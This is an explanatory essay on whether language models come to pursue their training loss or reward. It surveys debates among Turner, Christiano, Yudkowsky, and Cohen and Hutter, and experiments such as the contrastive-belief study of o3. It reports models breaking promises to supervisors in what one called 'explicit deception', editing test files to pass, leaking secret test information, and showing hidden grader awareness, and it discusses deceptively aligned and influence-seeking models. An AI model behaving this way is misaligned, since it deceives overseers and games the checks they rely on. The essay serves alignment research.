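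Barnett and colleagues also complain that the book offers almost no evidence from real models. The book's online material lists cases such as blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery, but they consider all of these recognizably human behaviour, and therefore evidence against alien motives. A commenter on their essay pointed out that ordinary selfish preferences would be enough to make a very powerful AI dangerous.

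A further objection, from Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, is that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. When reposting the review, the reviewer added that an experiment reported by Anthropic suggested AIs might be starting to want things. Models graded transcripts after being told how their grades would affect each transcript's author. When a negative grade would lead to punishment, they gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When a positive grade would lead to punishment, they gave positive grades only 3% of the time. The grades clearly depended on the stated consequences, as they would if the models wanted to prevent punishment, but a model with no goal of its own might give the same grades by imitating a kind person.

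## Does knowing the loss still help to predict what a model will do?

A model whose goals don't include low loss could still behave most of the time as though they did. People could then use the loss to predict what the model will write without first working out its goals. Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, defended this kind of prediction in a 2022 reply to a post by Alex Turner. Turner had complained that people in the field used "loss" to mean four different things.

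### Four uses of "loss"

Each of the four uses can appear in an ordinary sentence about a language model:

| What "loss" refers to | Example | Turner's advice |
|---|---|---|
| The computation run in training | "On the last batch, the training program calculated a loss of 2.9 nats per token." | Keep |
| The mathematical function | "If two tokens are equally likely, giving each a probability of 0.5 minimizes the expected loss." | Keep |
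| Something that "represents" a goal | "This loss function represents the goal of writing good novels." | Drop |
| What an agent wants to be low | "The model picks its words to keep its loss down." | Use only as shorthand, and say which loss |

Turner keeps the first two because they refer to definite things, though the two can differ. If a bug made the training program skip every tenth token, the mathematical function would still cover the whole text, but only what the program computed could have changed the weights.

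The third use is less clear. Suppose someone announces a loss function perfectly aligned with the goal of writing good novels. Turner asked what we should then expect to see and found no clear answer, because the announcer hasn't said how the trained system would think. Turner would prefer that developers describe the thinking they want and explain why a particular loss would produce it.

A commenter defended part of the third use, wanting terms to distinguish two kinds of failure. In one, the reward function gives high scores to behaviour the programmer didn't want, and a better function would fix that. In the other, the function scores behaviour exactly as the programmer wished but the system still acquires the wrong aim, so changing the function would only make things worse. Turner accepted the distinction but preferred to say which bad actions were rewarded, and in which situations.

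The fourth use is the literal view of GPT, which Turner criticizes as ambiguous. An agent that wants low loss might want a small number in the computer memory that stores the loss, or it might want to predict all future text perfectly. Tampering with the memory would achieve only the first goal.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano thought it often helps to ask whether a bad behaviour would get a high loss in training. If it would, gradient descent should eventually remove it. The remaining worries are that gradient descent may fail to find the improvement, or that the behaviour may do catastrophic harm before training corrects it. Christiano also argued that training a model for low loss across a broad range of settings gives prima facie reason to expect low loss in other settings.

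Neither argument depends on the model's goals, but the second depends on how broad the range is. In CoinRun, even 100,000 training levels were too narrow because the coin was in the same place in all of them.

Turner asked what rival method of prediction Christiano had in mind, and whether it was just to assume that GPT-3 reliably minimizes prediction error. In Christiano's more careful method, the forecaster first estimates which facts GPT-3 knows and what kinds of reasoning it can do. The forecaster then treats the prompt as a piece of training text and works out the best next-token prediction that something with this knowledge and ability could make.

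Suppose a prompt shows a child's multiplication homework with four wrong answers out of five, and breaks off after "6 × 7 =". GPT-3 may well have learned that the answer is 42. But a page with so many mistakes probably continues with another one, so Christiano's method predicts that GPT-3 will assign much of its probability to wrong answers. Someone who thought GPT-3 was trying to be right would predict 42. If the prompt asks for the prime factors of a 200-digit number, the method predicts plausible but wrong digits, because GPT-3 can't work out the real ones.

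Christiano believed that many people already predicted GPT-3's behaviour in roughly this way, that it generally worked well, and that thinking more carefully about the training text explained many of the apparent errors. He expected this advice to be an extremely strong entry in a contest to write short advice for forecasting GPT-3's behaviour.

Nobody in the exchange ran such a contest, so the evidence is Christiano's experience. The method is also somewhat hard to test, because a forecaster whose prediction fails can always revise the estimate of what GPT-3 knew. Christiano acknowledged that the forecasts depend on such estimates. Still, the method gives definite answers to questions like the homework one. Christiano reasonably suggested that an account based on what training makes a model "try" to do should also help with existing language models, either by predicting their behavior better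 or by adding something to forecasts like these.

Christiano wrote that gradient descent could plausibly find a system that reasons explicitly about how to get a low loss, but could also plausibly find one that nobody could describe as pursuing goals at all. Christiano did not conclude that GPT-3 has low loss as its goal. The Alignment Research Center wanted training methods for which nobody could tell a plausible story that ends with the AI killing people, so it could not rely on either outcome.

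### An easier objective to instil

If training does give a model an objective, accurate prediction may be among the easier ones to get right. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) call training a model to predict accurately the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, because the objective is so simple. Human welfare takes much more to specify, so a network might more easily learn a cruder aim that usually goes along with it, as evolution gave animals a dislike of pain. A cruder substitute for prediction would simplify the objective less.

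However, a simple objective can still be ambiguous. The candidate objectives for GPT-3 (predict the next word, predict it as if reading a typical page from 2019, and so on) are all about equally simple, but they lead to different predictions for a news story dated 2026. Hubinger and colleagues similarly note that it is unclear whether a model trained only on text from the past will generalize to later dates.

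"Conditioning Predictive Models" describes training a language model as training it to predict what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world lead to text on the internet, which developers then collect, filter and split into tokens. To predict its output, a model has to infer the hidden state of the world behind the text. Suppose a model is given text in which Evan Hubinger is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about Hubinger might infer that he is moving home to be near family. A model that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake. Both models are predicting as well as they can, but they continue the story differently. This is why Christiano's method needs an estimate of the model's knowledge as well as the loss function.

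Hubinger and colleagues propose using such models safely by giving them prompts whose most likely continuation is something useful, such as the result of a long research project. This plan depends on the model being a predictor of this kind, which they treat as a hypothesis. The alternatives they list include a loose collection of rules of thumb, an agent that pursues a proxy such as grammatical sentences, and a deceptive agent trying to gain power. They also distinguish an agent that minimizes its loss from one that maximizes its predictive accuracy over the long run. Only the long-run maximizer would have a reason to choose early outputs that make later ones easier to predict, and the plan assumes that the model does not do this.

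They argue that the training objective settles little about how a model will behave. They write that if people know only that a model was trained on prediction, "there is nothing we can safely do with it", because it could do anything outside the training distribution. Even a perfect predictor could be dangerous. If someone asked it for a brilliant paper from the future, it might judge that an AI would probably have written such a paper, and then predict what a hostile AI would write.

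### Predictors and imitators

In his short 2023 essay "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators", Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a different conclusion from the loss function. He argued against the idea that a model trained on human writing can become no more intelligent than the people who wrote it.

Yudkowsky's main point is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. A person can produce the line "8633, 89, 97" by multiplying 89 by 97. A model that has read only "8633" must factor it to know what comes next, and for very large primes no known method could do that in a reasonable time. Similarly, scientists writing the results section of a paper only have to report what happened, while the model has to work it out in advance.

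The same holds for mistakes. Someone who makes an error doesn't need to understand it, but a model with low loss has to predict which error that person will make. Yudkowsky compared such a model to an actress who plays a character's errors accurately without being prone to them. Since predicting human text is a different and harder task than being human, he thought it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way people do.

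Christiano, replying in the comments, agreed that GPT is best thought of as a predictor and that nothing would cap it at human level in the limit. But the loss function alone doesn't determine whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or does it by predicting what a person would say. To tell the two apart, Christiano suggested asking a model for the outcome of a news story, and then asking it to continue a text in which a person reasons about the outcome step by step. If the second forecast is better, much of the model's ability comes from copying people's reasoning steps. Christiano thought each approach was better in some respects, and expected AI to transform the world long before it came close to perfect prediction, so the question would stay empirical.

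Christiano also doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction reveals much about real models. If an opponent in rock paper scissors showed you their move in advance, but encrypted, perfect play would require breaking the encryption. In one sense, that makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games isn't impressive, because it could do that by moving at random.

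Another commenter argued that people would like to predict winning lottery numbers, but that this wish tells us very little about how they think. A model with limited computing power has to use it where it lowers the loss most. The way to predict a person's systematic errors with the least computation may be to reproduce the reasoning that leads to them, which is close to imitation. Predicting random errors may not be worth the computation at all.

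Yudkowsky is right about capability, and human data can be used to get more than imitation from a model. One reader supposed that a GPT trained on human chess games would learn to play only human chess. Someone pointed out in reply that if the records name the winner before listing the moves, a user could write at the top that White wins, and a good enough predictor would then play White better than the people it learned from. But Yudkowsky's further claim, that such a model would probably not think like a person, depends on which methods of prediction are easy for a real network, and we can't learn that from the loss function.

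### Is a good imitator safe?

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues from the training objective that a very advanced system trained to do what a person would do next very likely wouldn't take control of humanity and then let everyone die. An advanced imitator should imitate people well. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so a system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person.

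Most of the paper answers six arguments to the contrary. One, which the paper attributes to Yudkowsky, is close to the claim that a model wants low loss. According to this argument, predicting well sometimes requires deciding what to pay attention to, so a network might contain a part that makes these decisions with accurate prediction as its goal. That part might then realize that it could predict better if it controlled the world's resources.

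Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would need some picture of what its decisions do. Its decisions have only ever had effects inside the computation, where they changed what it attended to and how good the prediction was. The simplest picture that fits this experience includes only those effects. The network must know a lot about the Earth to predict people, but that knowledge need not include a rule for how its own choices would affect the Earth. Such a rule would add complexity that nothing in the network's experience requires.

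They also answer the argument about deceptive alignment, in which a network predicts well only to avoid modification. Such a network would need one part that works out what a person would do, and a scheming part that passes the answer on. Passing it on is the scheming part's only useful job in training, and they write that "A rock could do that." Gradient descent would therefore tend to replace the scheming part with something simpler, or put its weights to better use, such as spotting exceptions. They say this is not a knockdown argument. It is most convincing if the two parts are separate. If a network used the same planning machinery to scheme and to imitate people who plan, training could not remove that machinery without making the imitation worse.

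A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the first step of the simple argument. No human has taken total control, but no human has had the power to, so there is no data on what people would do with it. The commenter thought some people probably would subjugate everyone else. The commenter also thought imitation learning was likely safe, but mainly because it seemed unlikely to give an AI that much power. The objection is serious because a person might behave terribly in a situation no one has faced, and an accurate imitation of that person would do the same.

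The argument also assumes that a model with low training loss will have low loss in situations unlike its training data. Christiano offered this only as prima facie reasoning. The argument is persuasive as a claim about what is likely, and its title is no stronger than that.

It also applies to few of the systems people use, because today's assistants have gone through reinforcement learning as well. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes current leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that are penalized for departing from the probabilities of a purely predictive base model. It concludes that this penalty, called KL regularization, is not a reliable safeguard.

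Some arithmetic suggests why. If the agent is certain to take an action, the penalty equals the base model's loss on that action, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the base model gave it. For a probability of one in 1,000, the penalty is only 6.9 nats, which a large enough reward can outweigh. A base model that is properly unsure what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation can't give every harmful action a probability far below one in 1,000.

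### What loss measures well

Loss has proved most useful as a measure of capability. Pachocki argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor, or equivalently a compressor. The two are equivalent because a program can use a model's predictions to store each token in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. A token given a probability of one half takes one bit, and one given a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten, so better predictions let the program store the same text in less space.

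According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had an average loss (log-perplexity) of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test code, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures are in nats per token, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Cotra and Denain date a change in the rate of improvement to February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

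A lower loss therefore goes with a more capable model, but you can't tell from the loss which abilities the model will have. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering.

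Lorica (2026) describes a similar pair of models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

The recent fall in loss has not come with a matching jump in two broader indices of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use many tokens of output. This would explain the gap, because loss is measured one token at a time and an agent's task may take many thousands.

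Pretraining loss is a much worse guide to a model's goals. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless, among other things. If a developer trains one copy of a base model to flatter users and another to correct them, both start with the same pretraining loss. Pachocki's proposal for using loss as a safety measure allows for this. As Kaplan describes it, developers would agree on limits based partly on loss, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached some milestone. They would use loss to decide when to examine a model's behaviour more closely, but would need other methods to examine it.

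Even in a base model, average loss can hide rare behaviour. Suppose a model pursues its own aim at one token in a million, and gives the correct token there a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.5. Its loss at that token rises by 3.9 nats, but its average loss rises by only 0.0000039 nats. Even in the slow period before 2026, the yearly improvement in OpenAI's models was thousands of times larger.

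## Do experiments show models pursuing the signal that trained them?

Average loss reveals little about what a model pursues. An experiment can reveal more by changing what the model believes the training signal favours and checking whether its behaviour changes too. Researchers have done this with reward. Reward is the nearest testable counterpart of prediction loss because both change the weights from outside the network.

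Unlike loss, reward scores the model's own text, so the model can get a higher reward by writing something different. The reward comes from a grader, which might run a set of unit tests (small automatic checks on a program's output) or be a second model that rates style. By the time reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about graders, reward and cheating on tests.

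### Turner's claim about reward

Sam Ringer's post on models that never "get" reward drew on Alex Turner's July 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argued that reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents that mainly want reward. He called an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward.

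Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that makes the robot's recent actions more likely in similar situations. The robot's network was processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the update mostly strengthens computations about them. If the robot later works out that the button causes the updates, it could press the button itself. But that would only make it more likely to press the button again, and its training has given it no reason to want that.

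One objection is that the robot might think early on that putting rubbish away leads to reward, and the update would then strengthen that thought. Turner replied that if the training room has blue walls, the robot could equally think that putting rubbish away leads to blue walls. As in CoinRun, selecting agents for high reward also selects for whatever goes along with it, such as reaching the bin. An agent that already wants rubbish put away would have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it might make the agent stop caring about rubbish.

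Turner added that a similar lesson applies to loss, which also reshapes a network. Turner also stated several limits of the essay. It concerned methods that make actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed, without planning through a model of the environment. Turner had not analysed what happens when a language model is pretrained first. Turner also allowed that agents might care about reward to a lesser degree, and that training on very different tasks, such as mazes and sonnets, might strengthen thoughts about reward because such thoughts are useful in every task.

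### Exploiting a test and wanting reward

Today's language models meet both conditions. Developers pretrain them on text that discusses reward, then apply reinforcement learning to a wide range of tasks. The models often pass tests in ways nobody intended. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests.

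By 2025 people were asking Turner whether models had come to pursue reward after all. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the main theoretical reason to think they might have. A model that works out what the grader rewards, and acts on it, can score highly under almost any reward function. Training on many tasks should therefore strengthen that habit more than a trick that works on only one of them.

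Turner answered that exploiting flawed tests doesn't show a desire for reward, because people use "reward hacking" for two things. A model might try to raise the reward number for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the function that calculates it. Or it might produce a high-scoring output in an unintended way, such as by writing a program that contains the expected answers instead of calculating them. In Turner's view, nearly all known cases are of the second kind. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely, imitating stories about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else.

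Turner has given up one argument from 2022. It assumed that an agent would learn about reward only after training had given it other goals, just as people care about their friends before they learn about the brain's reward system. But a language model already knows about reward when reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one without a deliberate effort to do so. This prediction would be wrong if a model chose reward over finished work more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

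### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, use a less demanding definition. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model that scores well through habits alone doesn't count. Their definition allows for degrees, and for a model that seeks reward on coding tasks but not in conversation.

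*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same team (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives a simple example. A user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Such examples are suggestive, but prompts are a poor way to measure the tendency because a capable model may disbelieve them or suspect a test. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a prompt that set a grader's preference against users' preferences, it treated the contrast as a test and sided with the users, as a model pursuing a good grade might also do.

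The researchers therefore put the information into each model's weights by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, set in a world where certain claims are true. In one such world, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to Python code that builds lists with a comprehension, a compact one-line form, than to code that uses a loop. The documents never showed an AI model doing what the grader rewards, because the trained model might then simply imitate that behavior.

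Teaching a model one belief at a time wasn't enough to show whom it was trying to please. The team trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the company's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented European regulation that required comprehensions. The model concluded that OpenAI's leadership would want it to obey European law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learned only that the grader liked comprehensions might write them because it inferred that users liked them too.

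To prevent this, Højmark and colleagues always set two parties against each other. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader *G* prefers a feature *f* and another party *D* prefers its opposite. They trained a second copy with the preferences reversed. If *R* is how often a copy's code has the feature, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

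Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%. The gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. It would be negative for a model that followed the other party, and about zero for one that followed neither.

The other party was users of language models, OpenAI's leadership or the invented European law. The law served as a control because a coding model has little reason to care about it. Besides comprehensions, the researchers used two other style choices: whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should catch errors or stop at once. None of these has a right answer, so a model has no independent reason to prefer one side. Each pair of beliefs took about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens, divided equally between the two parties.

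To average over several features, the team converted each rate to log-odds, ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)), before subtracting. This accounts for a rate of 90% having less room to rise than a rate of 50%. An increase of one unit in log-odds takes 50% to 73% but 90% only to 96%.

### A growing gap during o3's training

The team applied the method to four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't directly describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

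In every pairing that included the grader, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. Gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, stayed small and changed much less. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python exercises but mixed on two other sets, one of which contained longer programming exercises.

Højmark and colleagues concluded that several explanations could not adequately account for the growth, including that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better and that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to remember them. The small gaps between other parties don't rule out the first explanation on their own, because better recall would magnify an existing leaning towards the grader but leave a gap near zero where it was.

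A preference about quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, their preferences are swapped. The model then gets a coding task that it can finish only with a certain file-editing tool. The tool requires administrator rights, and to get them the model has to promise a supervisor never to use the tool.

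The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint's figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. In a second test, where the model had to falsify reports to a regulator or face bad consequences, the gap was also small early in training and large late.

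The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at about the same rate before it saw any documents about a ruthless grader, so those documents did not make it dishonest. The other set had the large effect. It made the checkpoint keep the promise, even though the company's leadership in that invented world wanted the task finished. This is good evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

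In a transcript the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, which an unfinished program would fail. It called its plan "explicit deception" and carried it out.

### Checking the measurement

Nobody knows what o3 was pursuing, so the team also tested models with known goals. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, each version showed the strongest preference for the party it had learned to please. On the three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader when the two conflicted. The team attributes this to weak training of that version, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader.

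Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied a more independent check. It had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and both had learned to pass by editing the files that contained the tests. The invented documents never mentioned this trick, but both models had become more sensitive to the grader's preferences about style:

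| Model | Behaviour measured | Gap in the grader's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Early o3 checkpoint | Breaking a promise | 16 points |
| Late o3 checkpoint | Breaking a promise | 78 points |
| Original gpt-oss-120b | Writing comprehensions | 33 points |
| gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit tests | Writing comprehensions | 86 points |
| Original Kimi K2.5 | Writing comprehensions | 2 points |
| Kimi K2.5 trained to exploit tests | Writing comprehensions | 15 points |

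The comprehension figures are averages over the three other parties. The measurements match Redwood's separate impression that this training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly than Kimi. Kimi's gaps may also be small because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership.

A gap of 86 points is far too large to be due to chance. When Højmark and colleagues repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, with a different selection of the documents each time, the final rates varied by only 4 points. The selections overlapped heavily, so the 4-point spread probably understates the noise.

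### What the gap leaves open

A model could show this gap whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Suppose one model wants its grader's approval, and another wants to preserve some unrelated goal and expects a low score to lead to retraining. If both expect a grader that likes comprehensions, both would write them. Hubinger and colleagues described the second kind of model in 2019 and called it deceptively aligned. The researchers' definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both.

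The experiment also didn't give any model access to its reward. It measured how models respond to beliefs about graders, and in the promise-breaking task a working program would satisfy both the ruthless grader and the user who set the task. Turner's definition requires a choice between getting reward without doing the work and doing the work without getting reward. A model with an 86-point gap could still leave the reward function alone if given the chance to rewrite it. So the study is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue a grader's approval in some form, but Turner's prediction about reward optimizers could still be right.

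The evidence on how this tendency grows comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. The method also compares only the parties on its list. For example, OpenAI's written rules for its models might influence o3 more than the grader does, but nobody measured their influence.

### Signs of grader awareness inside Claude

The o3 study had to retrain a model to test it, but Anthropic has looked for similar thinking in its own models during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a case from early in training, in which a user asked the model to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier time, and did not ask the user about the date. Anthropic found this concerning because the model seemed to put appearing to succeed above succeeding. Anthropic did not see clear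 cases of such open reasoning in the finished model, which also misled users about its work less than earlier models had.

A model's written reasoning may be incomplete, though. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it.

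Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published the next month, goes further. The two models share one network. Anthropic used a tool that briefly describes in words a network's internal state at a single token. It applied the tool to 50 random tokens from each coding transcript and had a Claude model judge the descriptions. Because the tool's descriptions are sometimes false, Anthropic also compared the internal states with directions obtained from pairs of sentences in which only one sentence mentioned grading. The two methods broadly agreed.

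Most of the awareness they found was passive, meaning the model only recognized that a grader existed. In some cases the model seemed to be considering how to satisfy the grader, almost only in training environments that Anthropic had already marked as easy to exploit. Both kinds of awareness became more common in those environments as training went on, and the model almost never mentioned either in its text.

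To test whether the awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic pushed the model's internal states away from the grading directions. The model then flagged fewer minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct less often, and declared less often that it was following instructions. Its reward also fell. This suggests that the model had learned some of these habits to appeal to the grader, or at least that they depended on its representation of a grader. The push mainly changed how the model presented its work and had little effect on how it solved the problem. Anthropic saw no marked increase in bad behaviour.

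Grader awareness was low in transcripts of real work inside the company. When the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real work, the three habits became less common but grader awareness fell only a little. Something other than grader awareness must therefore contribute to the habits. None of these measurements came from the version of the network that Anthropic released.

Awareness of a grader is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than the gap in the o3 study. A student can know that a teacher will mark an essay and still care mostly about the subject. Højmark and colleagues therefore describe Anthropic's findings as consistent with their own trend but not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. The steering experiment does add evidence that their study lacks, because it changed a representation of grading in a model that had not been retrained on invented documents.

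### Other targets that would earn the same reward

Even a model that clearly pursues something close to reward need not pursue reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motives that would all do well in training because they aim at whatever causes training to keep them. It distinguishes three main cases:

- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high score for the whole attempt it is making.
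- A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about how strongly training will reinforce the action it is taking now.
- An influence-seeker wants to be the model that people end up deploying, and will give up reward if necessary.

The first two can be impossible to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, the return on an action at step *t* is the sum of the rewards that follow it, often with later ones discounted by a factor *γ*:

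$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If the grader gives a single score at the end and nothing is discounted, every action's return is that score. Both seekers then behave identically in training but might differ in what else they would do. Taking control of a company's computers requires many actions that work together, and a model that chooses each action only for that action's own return has less reason to coordinate them.

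Redwood Research suggests exposing reward-seekers with what it calls honest tests. Developers would truthfully offer a model full control of its weights and training inside an isolated computer system. A model that wants only immediate reward should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers then won't deploy it. An influence-seeker would refuse, to keep its chance of being deployed. But a reward-seeker might also refuse if it suspected a trick. And developers who trained models to pass such tests might make them more suspicious or accidentally select influence-seekers.

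These distinctions limit what we can learn from the o3 gap. A model with the goal of being deployed would also follow the grader's preferences if it predicted that a good score would lead to deployment. Redwood treats the cases as idealized and expects real models to have blurred mixtures of these motives and others.

The question of what a reward-seeking model would do when nobody is giving rewards restates the old objection about an undefined loss. Redwood Research calls the answer ambiguous, but thinks such a model might well keep acting as though it were in training. During training, a model that stopped acting this way whenever it wrongly believed training was over would lose reward, which puts some pressure on it not to stop. The pressure may be weak, because a model might never be as sure during training that it has been deployed as it would be in real deployment.

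### What this implies for prediction loss

The o3 results undermine the argument that a model can't pursue loss because it never receives that number. The late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed a grader rewarded, even though it had only read about that grader, just as it has read about prediction loss.

The main reason to expect models to seek reward applies less well to training loss. Graders differ from task to task, and a model that works out what a particular grader rewards can write something that scores higher. The loss formula is the same at every token, so there is nothing new to work out about it, and the model can't choose the text it is scored on. Knowing how developers collected and filtered the training text would help a model predict it, but the model can use that knowledge like any other fact about the text.

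The formula for return also shows which kind of loss-seeker pretraining could produce. If the reward at each token is minus the loss there, a prediction at position *t* affects only *r<sub>t</sub>*, because the later text is already fixed. A network that wanted low loss on each prediction separately would therefore make the same predictions on the training text as one that wanted low loss over the whole text. The GPT-2 commenter's fallback position in 2019 described the first kind of network, and the agent that Janus argued against is closer to the second.

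Højmark and colleagues did not test any model trained only on prediction. The original gpt-oss-120b, which had a gap of 33 points, had already been trained as an assistant, and even the earliest o3 checkpoint came from a reinforcement learning run. The smaller gap at that checkpoint fits the idea that reinforcement learning creates most of the tendency, but we can't assume the trend extends back to a base model.

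A similar test for a base model would have to separate low loss from accurate prediction of the text, which normally go together. Invented documents might do this. One copy of the model could be trained on documents stating that writers now use the American spelling "color" 80% of the time, but that a fault in the training program scores every instance of the word as though the writer had used the British "colour". A second copy could be trained on documents that make the same claims with the two spellings swapped. Both sets of documents would use the two spellings equally often, so that they don't teach a preference directly.

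The researchers would then give both copies ordinary sentences that break off just before the word. If the copies accept the documents and predict what writers write, the first should give "colour" a probability of about 0.2 and the second about 0.8, a gap (first minus second) of −60 percentage points. If they choose their predictions to lower the loss that the faulty program calculates, the probabilities should be close to 1 and 0, a gap of nearly +100 points.

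One problem with the test is that a base model might continue a sentence as though it were quoted in one of the invented documents, and so repeat that document's subject matter. A gap near zero would also be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts before their documents reliably affected behaviour, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the tendency is absent or that the documents failed to affect the model.
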